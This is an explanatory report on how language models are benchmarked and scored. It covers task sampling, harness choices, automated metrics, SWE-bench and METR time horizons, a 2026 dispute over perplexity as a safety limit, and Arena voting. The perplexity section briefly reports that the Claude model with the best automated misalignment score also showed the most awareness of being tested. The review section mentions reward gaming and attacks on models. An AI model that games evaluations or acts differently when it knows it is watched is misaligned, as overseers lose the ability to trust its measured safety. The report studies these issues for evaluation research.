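# How large language models are evaluated, and how reported results compare with real-world results

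## What does a reported score for a language model consist of?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). *LLMs4All* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides its training into two phases. During pre-training, the program processes an enormous collection of text and adjusts its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until it is good at predicting the next token. During fine-tuning, developers train it further on particular tasks, such as answering questions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. One model can translate a letter, write software and summarise a contract. Nobody programmed those abilities individually, so people have to test the model to find out how well it does each task, because they can't tell from its design.

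People usually test and compare language models with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The word comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove that supported a levelling rod at a reference point (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). Developers publish benchmark results when they release a model, and public leaderboards rank many models by score. The European Union's AI Act also gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

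A reported score is a number that a developer, a leaderboard or an outside evaluator publishes for a model on a benchmark. Someone deciding whether to pay for the model instead wants to know its real-world usefulness, meaning how much it improves its users' results after accounting for the time and money spent using and checking it.

### One score, taken apart

Suppose a developer announces that its new model scores 92% on legal reasoning. That score has five components: the ability the developer says it measured, a sample of tasks, a prompt and the software that delivered it, a metric, and a method of averaging the results.

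The ability is the part of a reported score that ends up in the headline. Eriksson and colleagues define a benchmark's data and metrics as "conceptualised as representing" a task or capability, and people can represent the same ability in different ways. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares several attempts for law. LawBench, which covers Chinese law, sorts its tasks into memorising, understanding and applying the law. LexEval, also Chinese, has six categories, including ethics. LegalBench, from the United States, includes spotting the legal issue in a set of facts, recalling a rule, applying it, and interpreting a statute. A developer could label a score on any of these "legal reasoning". Readers cannot tell from the label alone whether the tasks really measure that ability, which is a question of construct validity.

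Nobody can test a model on the whole of the law, so a legal benchmark contains a sample. Suppose it has 1,000 questions, and 600 of them show the model a contract clause and ask whether it is of a certain type. There are probably so many of these because somebody had already labelled a large set of contracts. Ni and colleagues report that most legal benchmarks rework material from legal competitions or public collections, most of which was created before anyone thought of testing large language models. LegalBench, for example, turned an older contract dataset into a series of yes-or-no tasks, one per type of clause. Reusing material is sensible, but the mix of questions then depends on what was available and may not resemble a law firm's work. Most of these benchmarks also cover the law of only one country. A firm that handles commercial leases in Scotland may find that none of the 1,000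 questions cover Scots law or leases.

The question reaches the model through a harness, the software that supplies prompts, tools, retries and limits during a test. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes some of the tester's choices at this stage. The prompt may contain only the question ("zero-shot"), put a few solved examples before it ("few-shot"), or include a request to reason step by step ("chain of thought"). A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Suppose the developer put five solved questions before each new one, asked each new question sixteen times and kept the most frequent answer. The firm's lawyers will type a question once, in their own words, so they will be using the same model in a different system from the one that scored 92%.

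The metric is the rule that turns the answers into a number. Here it is accuracy, the simplest one. A program compares each answer with a key and counts the matches. A correct "yes" counts as a match even if the model supported it with a court case that does not exist. The model loses one point for missing a clause that lets the landlord end the lease and one point for flagging a harmless clause, although no client would consider those errors equally serious.

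Last comes the averaging. These are the invented results by type of question:

| Type of question | Questions | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a contract clause | 600 | 582 | 97% |
| Recall a rule | 200 | 188 | 94% |
| Interpret a statute | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| Apply a rule to a client's facts | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All questions | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |

The developer divided 920 correct answers by 1,000 questions to get 92%. If it had given each type of question equal weight, the score would have been (97 + 94 + 80 + 60) / 4 = 82.75%. Both calculations are legitimate, but neither weighting matches the firm's work. Its lawyers spend most of their day applying rules to facts, and the model got 60% on that type of question, which made up only fifty of the 1,000.

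Even if the developer publishes the whole table, the firm still does not know how the model handles a ninety-page scanned lease, or what it does when a client has left out an important fact. The firm also does not know whether the wrong answers look wrong, which affects how long a lawyer would need to catch them.

### Test score, unaided quality and change in results

People use "performance" loosely for three quantities, and the firm's open questions concern the two that the developer did not measure.

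The first quantity is the score on the test, such as the 92%. The second is the quality of the model's unaided work in a real setting. To measure it, the firm would give the model actual jobs from its files and ask a partner whether the resulting lease review could go to the client as it stands. The third, real-world usefulness, is the change in a user's results. For the firm, this is the difference in time, errors or money between what its lawyers achieve with the model and what they would have achieved without it. Measuring this change properly requires an uplift trial, an experiment that compares people working with a model to people working without it or with a different one.

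A model that does good work unaided may still change results only slightly. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a lawyer needs 60 minutes to review a lease by hand. The model produces a review in one minute, and a partner would accept eight out of ten of its reviews unaltered. The lawyer cannot tell in advance which two are bad, so must check all ten. If checking means rereading the lease, which takes 45 minutes, and repairing a bad review takes another 50, the average time per lease is 1 + 45 + (0.2 × 50) = 56 minutes. The firm saves only four minutes per lease, even though 80% of the reviews were acceptable. If the model instead marks the passage behind each of its statements, and checking takes 10 minutes, the average falls to 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 minutes, a saving of 39 minutes with the same acceptance rate.

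Conversely, a model whose reviews no law partner would accept may still be worth its price if it points a tired lawyer to the one dangerous clause in fifty pages.

### A short history of benchmarks

Over about eight years, benchmark designers have moved from puzzles about sentences towards tasks that resemble real work. The early tests no longer distinguish between the best models.

GLUE, released in 2018, combined nine English tasks, such as judging whether a text expresses a positive opinion or whether one sentence follows from another. A common test for nine tasks was a real change because, according to Ni and colleagues, earlier systems did well on narrow tasks but failed to carry what they had learned from one to the next. BERT, a Google model, and its successors soon passed the human score on GLUE. Researchers released the harder SuperGLUE in 2019, but models came to score too high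 on that as well for it to separate them clearly, an early case of what the field calls saturation. Other tests from 2019 include HellaSwag, whose designers picked wrong answers that fooled the models of the day but would not fool a person.

MMLU, from 2020, covered a broader range of subjects, with multiple-choice questions on dozens of school, university and professional topics, including law. It suited models that could attempt a new task from a prompt, without separate training for it. BIG-bench followed, with 204 tasks that 442 researchers contributed to find what models could not yet do. HELM reported six measures besides accuracy. Conversation has no answer key, so MT-Bench used an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers.

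Evaluation has recently turned to agents, which are language models that work in several steps and use tools such as a browser or a code editor. In SWE-bench, the agent fixes problems that users reported in real software projects. In τ-bench, the agent deals with a customer over several turns while following a company's rules. TheAgentCompany consists of office tasks that involve browsing, programming and messaging colleagues. The harness matters even more for agents than for question-answering, because it determines which tools the model has and how many steps it may take.

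Tests like these come closer than GLUE did to measuring the quality of a model's unaided work. They still leave out the lawyer who has to check the output, so they don't measure how using the model changes a user's results.

### What reviews of the field have covered

Four reviews from 2025 and 2026 aim to cover the whole field. Two collect benchmarks. Ni and colleagues sorted 283 that they consider representative, and Wang and colleagues drew on more than 200. The other two collect research papers. Eriksson and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, followed citations to and from a few well-cited critical papers and found about 100 works from 2014 to 2024 that are mainly about problems with benchmarks. For *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) ran a conventional database search that returned 2,734 records. After removing duplicates, they screened 2,207 records,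 assessed 389 studies at source and kept 373.

These methods limit what each review can support. Eriksson and colleagues were looking for criticism and by default left out papers that introduce a new benchmark, so their collection is a good guide to the kinds of fault that exist, but not to how common they are. Ulurmak and Kurban searched more broadly but did not calculate an overall effect, because the studies used incompatible tests and outcomes. They also left to future updates the usual safeguard of having two reviewers screen studies independently, which guards against one reviewer's idiosyncrasies.

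The categories differ in the same way. Ni and colleagues classify tests by subject, separating general capabilities (language, knowledge, reasoning), particular domains such as law or chemistry, and particular targets such as safety or agents. Wang and colleagues use an analogy with people, which they call "anthropomorphic". In their scheme, a model has an intelligence quotient for general knowledge and reasoning, a professional quotient for expertise, an emotional quotient for alignment with human preferences and values, and a value quotient for its effects on society. They tie each quotient to a stage in the model's life, from pre-training to deployment, so that developers might use a poor result to identify which stage to repair. The invented legal score would be a domain benchmark result in the first scheme and a measure of professional quotient in the second.

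The two collections of papers sort problems instead. Eriksson and colleagues list nine, among them poor documentation, commercial incentives, gaming, and how quickly tests become too easy. Ulurmak and Kurban group the evidence into eight streams. Three concern measurement (the validity of benchmarks, contamination, and the reliability of LLM judges), and the rest cover safety testing, attacks on models, the gaming of training rewards, the internal workings of models, and governance.

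All four sources say that contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can inflate scores. They also say that fixed, one-off tests poorly represent settings that change, and that a single number describes a model badly. Their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be, because Ulurmak and Kurban cite the European review, and they and Wang and colleagues rely on the same earlier study of benchmark papers.

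The four reviews contain little evidence about measured outcomes in deployment. Ni and colleagues tabulate where each benchmark's data came from, how large it is, how testers grade it and how often other papers cite it, but these facts don't show whether a high-scoring model helped anyone. The closest evidence in the European review is a study by Blagec and others, which compared what clinicians said they needed from AI with the existing medical benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks did not address those needs, and none covered the most urgently requested tasks. The study is useful evidence about the benchmarks' relevance, but it is based on stated needs rather than results with patients.

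Wang and colleagues make the boldest claims, beginning with a "critical disconnect between benchmark scores and real-world utility". Most of their evidence compares one test with another. For instance, they report that among models above 85% on MMLU, MMLU scores often correlate at below 0.35 with AlignBench scores and with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. But selecting only high scorers narrows the range of MMLU scores, which by itself lowers the correlation. They also write, without giving a source for either figure, that exam scores correlate with real-world performance at below 0.4 and that compliance problems cause over 60% of deployment failures. Their formula for a model's overall utility multiplies the four quotients, and they concede that nobody has yet validated its coefficients. They do mention one result involving users, in which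 physicians working with AI were more accurate and more efficient than either working alone, but it also comes from a benchmark, built from 4,421 real diagnostic cases.

Ulurmak and Kurban explain why more benchmark data would not supply the missing information. If B is a model's score and C is its competence in whatever the test is for, the error in the score is |B − C|, provided that both are on a common scale. Running the benchmark yields only B, so estimating the error normally requires an outside measurement, such as an expert's verdict on the work or an outcome that resembles deployment. That measurement must also be independent of the benchmark, because if it reuses the same questions or the same judge, shared errors can make the two figures agree when they should not. In the law firm's case, B is 0.92, and C would have to come from something like partners' marks on lease reviews that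 the developer had never seen.

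## How are answers scored when they can be checked automatically?

An automated grader can mark thousands of answers at almost no cost, and it gives the same answers the same marks every time. It needs something definite to check against, such as the next word of a text, an answer key or a set of software tests. Metrics differ in what counts as a match, and each gives misleading marks in fairly predictable circumstances.

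### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, so testers can compute it without asking the model any questions. They take a text that was not in the training data and record the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^(log-perplexity).

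Suppose a model assigns four tokens of a lease probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, or 4. Guessing uniformly among four tokens at every step would give the same perplexity. Lower is better, and perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1. Developers also call log-perplexity "cross-entropy loss", or "pretraining loss" when they measure it on a model that has only been pre-trained.

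A model's perplexity depends on how its software cuts text into tokens. If one model divides a phrase into three tokens and another divides it into six, and both give the whole phrase a probability of 1/64, their perplexities are 4 and 2, even though they predicted the phrase equally well. Testers can avoid this by dividing by the number of bytes instead of tokens. Perplexity also depends on the text used. Magnusson and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called Paloma that measures perplexity on 546 domains of English and code, because a good result on one sample of text may not carry over to others. A model can also reach a low perplexity on a text full of mistakes by predicting the mistakes.

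### The dispute over perplexity in late 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on code from its own codebase. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers mostly harness intelligence that comes from the single, simple process of training a program to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a very large body of data. Pachocki therefore proposed using perplexity to compare developers and set shared safety standards. Labs would agree on limits, based partly on loss, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

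According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Pachocki favours perplexity because it summarises a wide range of abilities in one number, saturates less easily than benchmarks, and may give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Labs can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model's successful outputs. The published figures give this some support. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and Pachocki says transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity arrive below 0.8.

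Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but objected to using it as the basis for a limit. His main objection was that loss leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's losses with the same models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale:

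| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had losses of about 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

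Kaplan also argued that loss is easy to game. A developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the finished product, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pre-training. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would give up almost nothing, but to get a lower capability score it would have to make the product worse or lie. Kaplan's remaining worry was that a cap would push labs towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for the model with the weakest base model to 2.67 for the one with the strongest. Four models are not much evidence, and Kaplan acknowledged that the model with the best score also showed the most awareness that it was being tested.

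Two outside analyses bear on the main objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. At a fixed base-model perplexity, their capability index still rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading labs, which Ivanov does not assume, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of the evaluation group METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The capability index did not speed up as much, as 机器之心 notes, so changes in log-perplexity do not seem to translate into changes in the index at a stable rate.

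I think these figures show that Kaplan is right that perplexity cannot rank finished models. Pachocki's argument about early warning is stronger, because a lower bound on capability is enough to justify a warning. But the two labs measure loss on different data and in different units, so for now a reader can compare the shapes of their curves but not the heights. Someone choosing a product learns little from either curve, since both describe models before the training that turns them into assistants.

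### Multiple-choice accuracy

To compute accuracy on multiple-choice questions, testers first have to determine which option the model picked. There are two common ways to do this.

One way to score a multiple-choice question is to compute the probability that the model gives to the text of each option and treat the most probable option as its answer. This puts long options at a disadvantage, because the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the correct option has six tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and a wrong option has two tokens with a probability of 0.2 each. The products are 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016 and 0.2² = 0.04, so the wrong option is chosen. If the tester instead takes the average probability per token, the correct option scores 0.5 and the wrong one 0.2, so the correct option is chosen.

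The other way is to let the model write its answer and have a program search for the letter. This is closer to how people use a chatbot, but the score depends on the search rule. For example, a program that takes the first standalone capital letter would record "A tenant may leave after two months, so C" as A.

Under both methods, lucky guesses count as correct. With four options, a model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest will score about 62.5%.

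### Exact match and token F1

For short written answers, the strictest metric is exact match, which gives 1 if the answer is identical to the key and 0 otherwise. Graders usually ignore capitals, punctuation and articles. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision (P) is the share of the answer's words that appear in the key, recall (R) is the share of the key's words that appear in the answer, and

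F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the question is what notice a tenant must give, and the answer key is "three months written notice". A model that answers "three months" gets 0 for exact match. Its precision is 2/2 and its recall is 2/4, so its F1 is 0.67. Another model answers "six months written notice", which is wrong. Three of its four words match, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75, and it scores higher than the model that was right. Word overlap works fairly well when most answers are names or dates, but it fails when a single word determines whether the answer is correct.

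### BLEU and ROUGE

Longer texts have the same problem in a more serious form. BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002 for machine translation, compares a model's text with a human reference by counting shared sequences of one to four words. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of the model's sequences of each length that also occur in the reference, then

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where BP is a penalty for texts shorter than the reference. ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 for summaries, mostly counts in the other direction. ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference's words that the model's text contains, and ROUGE-2 is the same for pairs of neighbouring words.

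Take the reference "the tenant must pay the rent on the first day of each month", and score two sentences against it:

| Model's sentence | Meaning | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rent is due from the lessee at the start of every month | correct | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
| the landlord must pay the rent on the first day of each month | wrong | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The correct paraphrase shares five single words with the reference but no pair of neighbouring words, so p₂ is zero, which makes the whole product zero. The other sentence has the wrong person paying the rent and scores 0.84. Testers normally compute BLEU over a whole collection of texts, which makes a score of zero unlikely, and they can supply several references to allow for different wordings. Even with these remedies, a fluent model has many good ways to phrase an answer, and the references include only a few of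 them.

### Calibration error

The lawyer in the earlier example had to check all ten lease reviews because nothing indicated which two were bad. A confidence figure on each review could help, provided that it was accurate. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 90% confidence, about 90% are right. Testers take the confidence from the model's token probabilities or ask the model to state it, sort the answers into bins by confidence, and compute

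expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total.

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 26 (65%) are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11 percentage points.

A low calibration error does not guarantee useful confidence figures. The same model gets 71 of its 100 answers right, so if it gave every answer a confidence of 71%, its calibration error would be zero, but the figures would not help the lawyer decide which reviews to check. Calibration error is therefore best read alongside a measure of how well the confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones.

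### Unit tests and pass@k

Graders check a model's code by running unit tests, which are small programs that call the code with chosen inputs and check the outputs. Comparing the code with a reference solution is a poor test because programmers can write the same function in many ways. HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that OpenAI released in 2021, made unit tests the standard way to grade generated code.

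A grade based on tests is only as reliable as those tests. For example, if a function meant to recognise leap years is tested only on 2023 and 2024, one that just checks whether the year is divisible by four will pass, although it gives the wrong answer for 1900.

Models produce different code on different attempts, and HumanEval's designers reported pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. To estimate it, a tester generates n attempts at a problem, where n is at least k, and counts the c attempts that pass. There are C(n,k) ways to choose k attempts out of n. A choice contains no passing attempt only if all k come from the n − c failures, and there are C(n−c,k) ways to do that. The share of choices with no passing attempt is therefore C(n−c,k) / C(n,k), which gives

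pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k).

With n = 10, c = 3 and k = 5, there are C(10,5) = 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10 answers, and C(7,5) = 21 of them contain only failures. So pass@5 = 1 − 21/252 ≈ 92%, while a single attempt succeeds 30% of the time. The tester then averages pass@5 over all problems.

The 92% is useful to someone who has tests that can pick out the working attempt. The 30% is probably more useful to someone without such tests, who has to read up to five programs to find one that works. Some testers instead require every one of several attempts to succeed, which produces much lower figures.

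### How a SWE-bench task is built and graded

HumanEval problems are a few lines long. SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies unit tests to changes in large existing programs. Its designers obtained the tasks from the public history of open-source projects:

1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects.
2. They kept those that the project had merged, that resolved a problem somebody had reported, and that added or changed tests. New tests suggest that the contributor had written a check for the fix.
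3. They split each change into the fix itself and the tests.
4. They restored the project to its state just before the change, added the new tests, and ran the test files with and without the fix. They kept the task only if at least one test failed without the fix and passed with it.

This left 2,294 tasks. In each one, the model receives the text of the problem report and the old version of the code, but not the human fix or the tests. The reported problem might be, for instance, that the program crashes when exporting a file with a space in its name.

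The model, or an agent running on it, returns a set of edits. The harness applies them to the old code, adds the tests from the original human fix and runs two groups of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed before that fix and passed after it, so they check whether the problem is gone. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed both before and after, so they check whether the model has broken something else. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and the reported score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

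The contributor wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so a good solution can fail if the tests require the exact wording of an error message that the problem report never mentioned. A fix that works for only one file name can also pass if that is the only name the tests use. Audits have found faulty tests like these, and maintainers reject some code that passes.

### METR's time horizon

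A benchmark percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks are. METR instead expresses results in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs to complete tasks on which the model succeeds half the time.

METR gives people a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. Where it has no timing for a task, it estimates one. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR records which attempts succeed. For each model, it fits a logistic curve:

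probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is 1/2. The fitting program picks the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two minutes counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from one hour to two hours.

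Suppose the fit gives h = 60 minutes and β = 0.8. The predicted success rate is then 83% on 15-minute tasks and 17% on four-hour tasks. A user who needs a success rate of at least 80% would be limited to tasks of about 18 minutes or less. The horizon does not measure how long the agent runs, and an agent may finish a one-hour task in a few minutes.

The tasks also differ in more than length. *anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a forum essay from shortly before GPT-5's release, argues that METR's short tasks tend to be easy ones such as web searches, while the long ones tend to require specialised knowledge of machine learning. If so, the horizon reflects a mixture of coding ability, expertise and the ability to sustain long tasks. It can still rank models that attempted the same tasks, but a model with a one-hour horizon may not be able to do half of all one-hour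 jobs in a law office.

The method also needs tasks that the best models fail. According to an Anthropic text reposted by 53AI, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, near the top of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

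### What the choice of metric can change

Two testers can agree on which answers are correct and still rank the same models in opposite orders, because they summarize the results differently. Suppose two models each make ten attempts at each of ten programming problems. Model A solves each problem in three of its ten attempts. Model B solves four of the problems on every attempt and never solves the other six. Model B ranks higher by the share of attempts that succeed (40% to 30%), while Model A ranks higher by the share of problems solved at least once (100% to 40%).

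| | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 92% |
| Model B | 40% | 40% |

Model B scores higher when each problem gets one attempt, but Model A scores higher by a wide margin when each gets five. A developer that reports only one of these results therefore determines which model looks better.

The metric can also affect how sudden progress looks. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long, the grader requires an exact match, and each token has the same independent chance p of being right. The whole answer is then right with probability p²⁰. As successive models raise p from 80% to 85%, 90%, 95% and 99%, the exact-match score goes from 1% to 4%, 12%, 36% and 82%. A graph of exact-match scores would therefore show little progress at first and then a sharp rise, even though p improved steadily.

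Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in 2023 about "emergent abilities", which seem to appear abruptly as models grow. They found that over 92% of the emergent abilities researchers had claimed on BIG-bench appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives no partial credit. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a more recent paper from Apple, also suggests that the underlying progress is smoother. It found that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple power law in the training budget, as long as the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed.

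Not every such leap is an artefact, though. If the 20 tokens are a bank account number, an answer with 19 of them right is useless, so the customer's experience does follow the exact-match curve.

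## How are answers scored when there is no single right answer?

Suppose a café owner gives a chatbot her lease and asks whether her landlord can make her leave early, and what she should do. Many different replies would help her, so no answer key or software test can determine which of two replies is better. Testers collect votes from ordinary users, ask another language model to judge the replies, or have experts assess them.

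In this invented case, the lease lets the landlord end it with six months' notice. The tenant can then claim compensation, but only if she writes to the landlord within 28 days of the notice. Two models reply:

- Answer A is 600 words long, with headings and bold text. It gives the notice period, mentions the compensation and explains her next steps in plain language, but it leaves out the 28-day deadline.
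- Answer B is 120 words of plain text. It gives the notice period, the compensation and the deadline, with clause numbers, but no advice on what to do next.

### User votes and the Bradley–Terry rating

The best-known voting site is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for the left model, the right model, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes people cast after learning the names don't affect the ranking. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site uses comparisons instead of scores because it is hard to get many different people to apply one scoring scale consistently.

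A simple percentage of wins would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a strength, written ξ, and assumes that

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ξ_X − ξ_Y))).

A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Multiplying each strength by 400/ln 10 and adding a constant turns it into a rating R, so that

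P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_X − R_Y)/400)).

For a lead of 100 points, this is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 1/1.562, so the higher-rated model should win about 64% of the votes that pick a winner. The 400 is a convention from chess ratings. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent point out in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) that it makes a 400-point lead correspond to odds of ten to one. If answers A and B are typical of their models, and 62 of 100 voters prefer A, then A's model leads by about 85 points.

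The formula also predicts results for models that have never been compared directly. If X leads Y by 100 points and Y leads Z by 100, X should beat Z 76% of the time. This assumes that a model's single rating holds for whatever people ask it, which is only roughly true. When Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b on 30 prompts per topic, using an LLM judge, GPT-4 won 97% of the time on game programming but 53% on film recommendations. The rating gap between two models therefore depends partly on what visitors ask.

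Ratings are also relative, so a model can gain points by giving the less bad of two bad answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote, which fits the idea that better models had raised everyone's expectations. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat in 2024. Votes seem to be a steadier guide to which model people prefer than to whether either model is good enough.

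### What voters reward

Voters on Chatbot Arena reward length and formatting as well as content. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures how strongly different traits of an answer are associated with winning there. Structured formatting had a strength of 0.17 and verbosity 0.16, compared with 0.11 for factual correctness. Admitting uncertainty counted slightly against an answer. Part of the difference may be because two answers differ in length more often than in correctness, but the order is still a problem for anyone who reads the ratings as a measure of accuracy.

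People may not be aware of this preference. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's stated priorities with their ratings of AI responses. Length carried the most weight in the ratings, even though the survey of priorities never mentioned it. Tastes also varied, with 32% of participants praising detail in their written comments and 12% praising brevity.

Zilinskas and colleagues tried to separate these influences in 137,293 French votes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. They found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, after accounting for which model wrote each answer and the other features they measured. The same difference in length went with 8% higher odds, and in variety of vocabulary with 17%. These effects are small in a single vote, since 11% higher odds turn an even contest into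 a 52.6% chance, but they can matter a lot on a leaderboard where many models have similar ratings. The link between bold text and winning was much weaker in conversations of several turns (3% higher odds) than in single-turn ones (16%). Longer conversations may give people time to look past the formatting, although the people who continue a conversation may also differ from those who don't.

### Style control

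Arena adjusts for these preferences with a method called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the differences in style between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length alone, it becomes

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ξ_X − ξ_Y + γz))), where z = (length_X − length_Y) / (length_X + length_Y).

The program uses all the votes to estimate γ, the effect of length, together with the models' strengths. Dividing by the total length makes 20 extra words count more in a short answer than in a long one. For the café owner's answers, z is (600 − 120)/720, or 0.67. Suppose that, with the estimated γ, an answer with this advantage would win 57% of votes between equally strong models. Answer A won 62%. After the adjustment, its model should therefore win only 55% against an equally long answer, and its lead falls from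 85 points to 36.

Li and colleagues also included headers, bold text and lists, and found that length had by far the largest effect. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

But extra length can make an answer better. Some of answer A's extra words explain what the café owner should do next, and style control discounts those along with the padding. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the effects of style and content. That would take an experiment that changes an answer's style while keeping its content the same.

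Comparisons with other tests haven't settled whether the adjustment helps. On Compar:IA, adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. For the 38 models that also had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rank correlation with that index was 0.72 before adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. The difference between the first two correlations could easily be due to chance. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. That seems right, because if a model drops thirty places after adjustment, much of its raw position came from features a buyer may not want.

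### How far to trust the votes

The case for voting is that the prompts are fresh, the voters don't know which model they are judging, and there are far more voters than any laboratory could hire. Arena also publishes its ranking code and part of its data, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, and corrects faults as it finds them. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies, so Arena added both effects to its ranking formula, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

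Chiang and colleagues tested the quality of the votes by having Berkeley graduate students judge a sample of battles again. The students didn't know which model had written which answer and spent three to five minutes on each battle, checking facts with a search engine. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attributed most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

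These percentages are less impressive than they look because one side in every battle was GPT-4-Turbo, which nearly everyone usually preferred. Two people who each picked it at random in 80% of battles would still agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The check therefore shows that voters can usually recognise a much stronger model, but it is weaker evidence of how well they distinguish two similarly strong ones.

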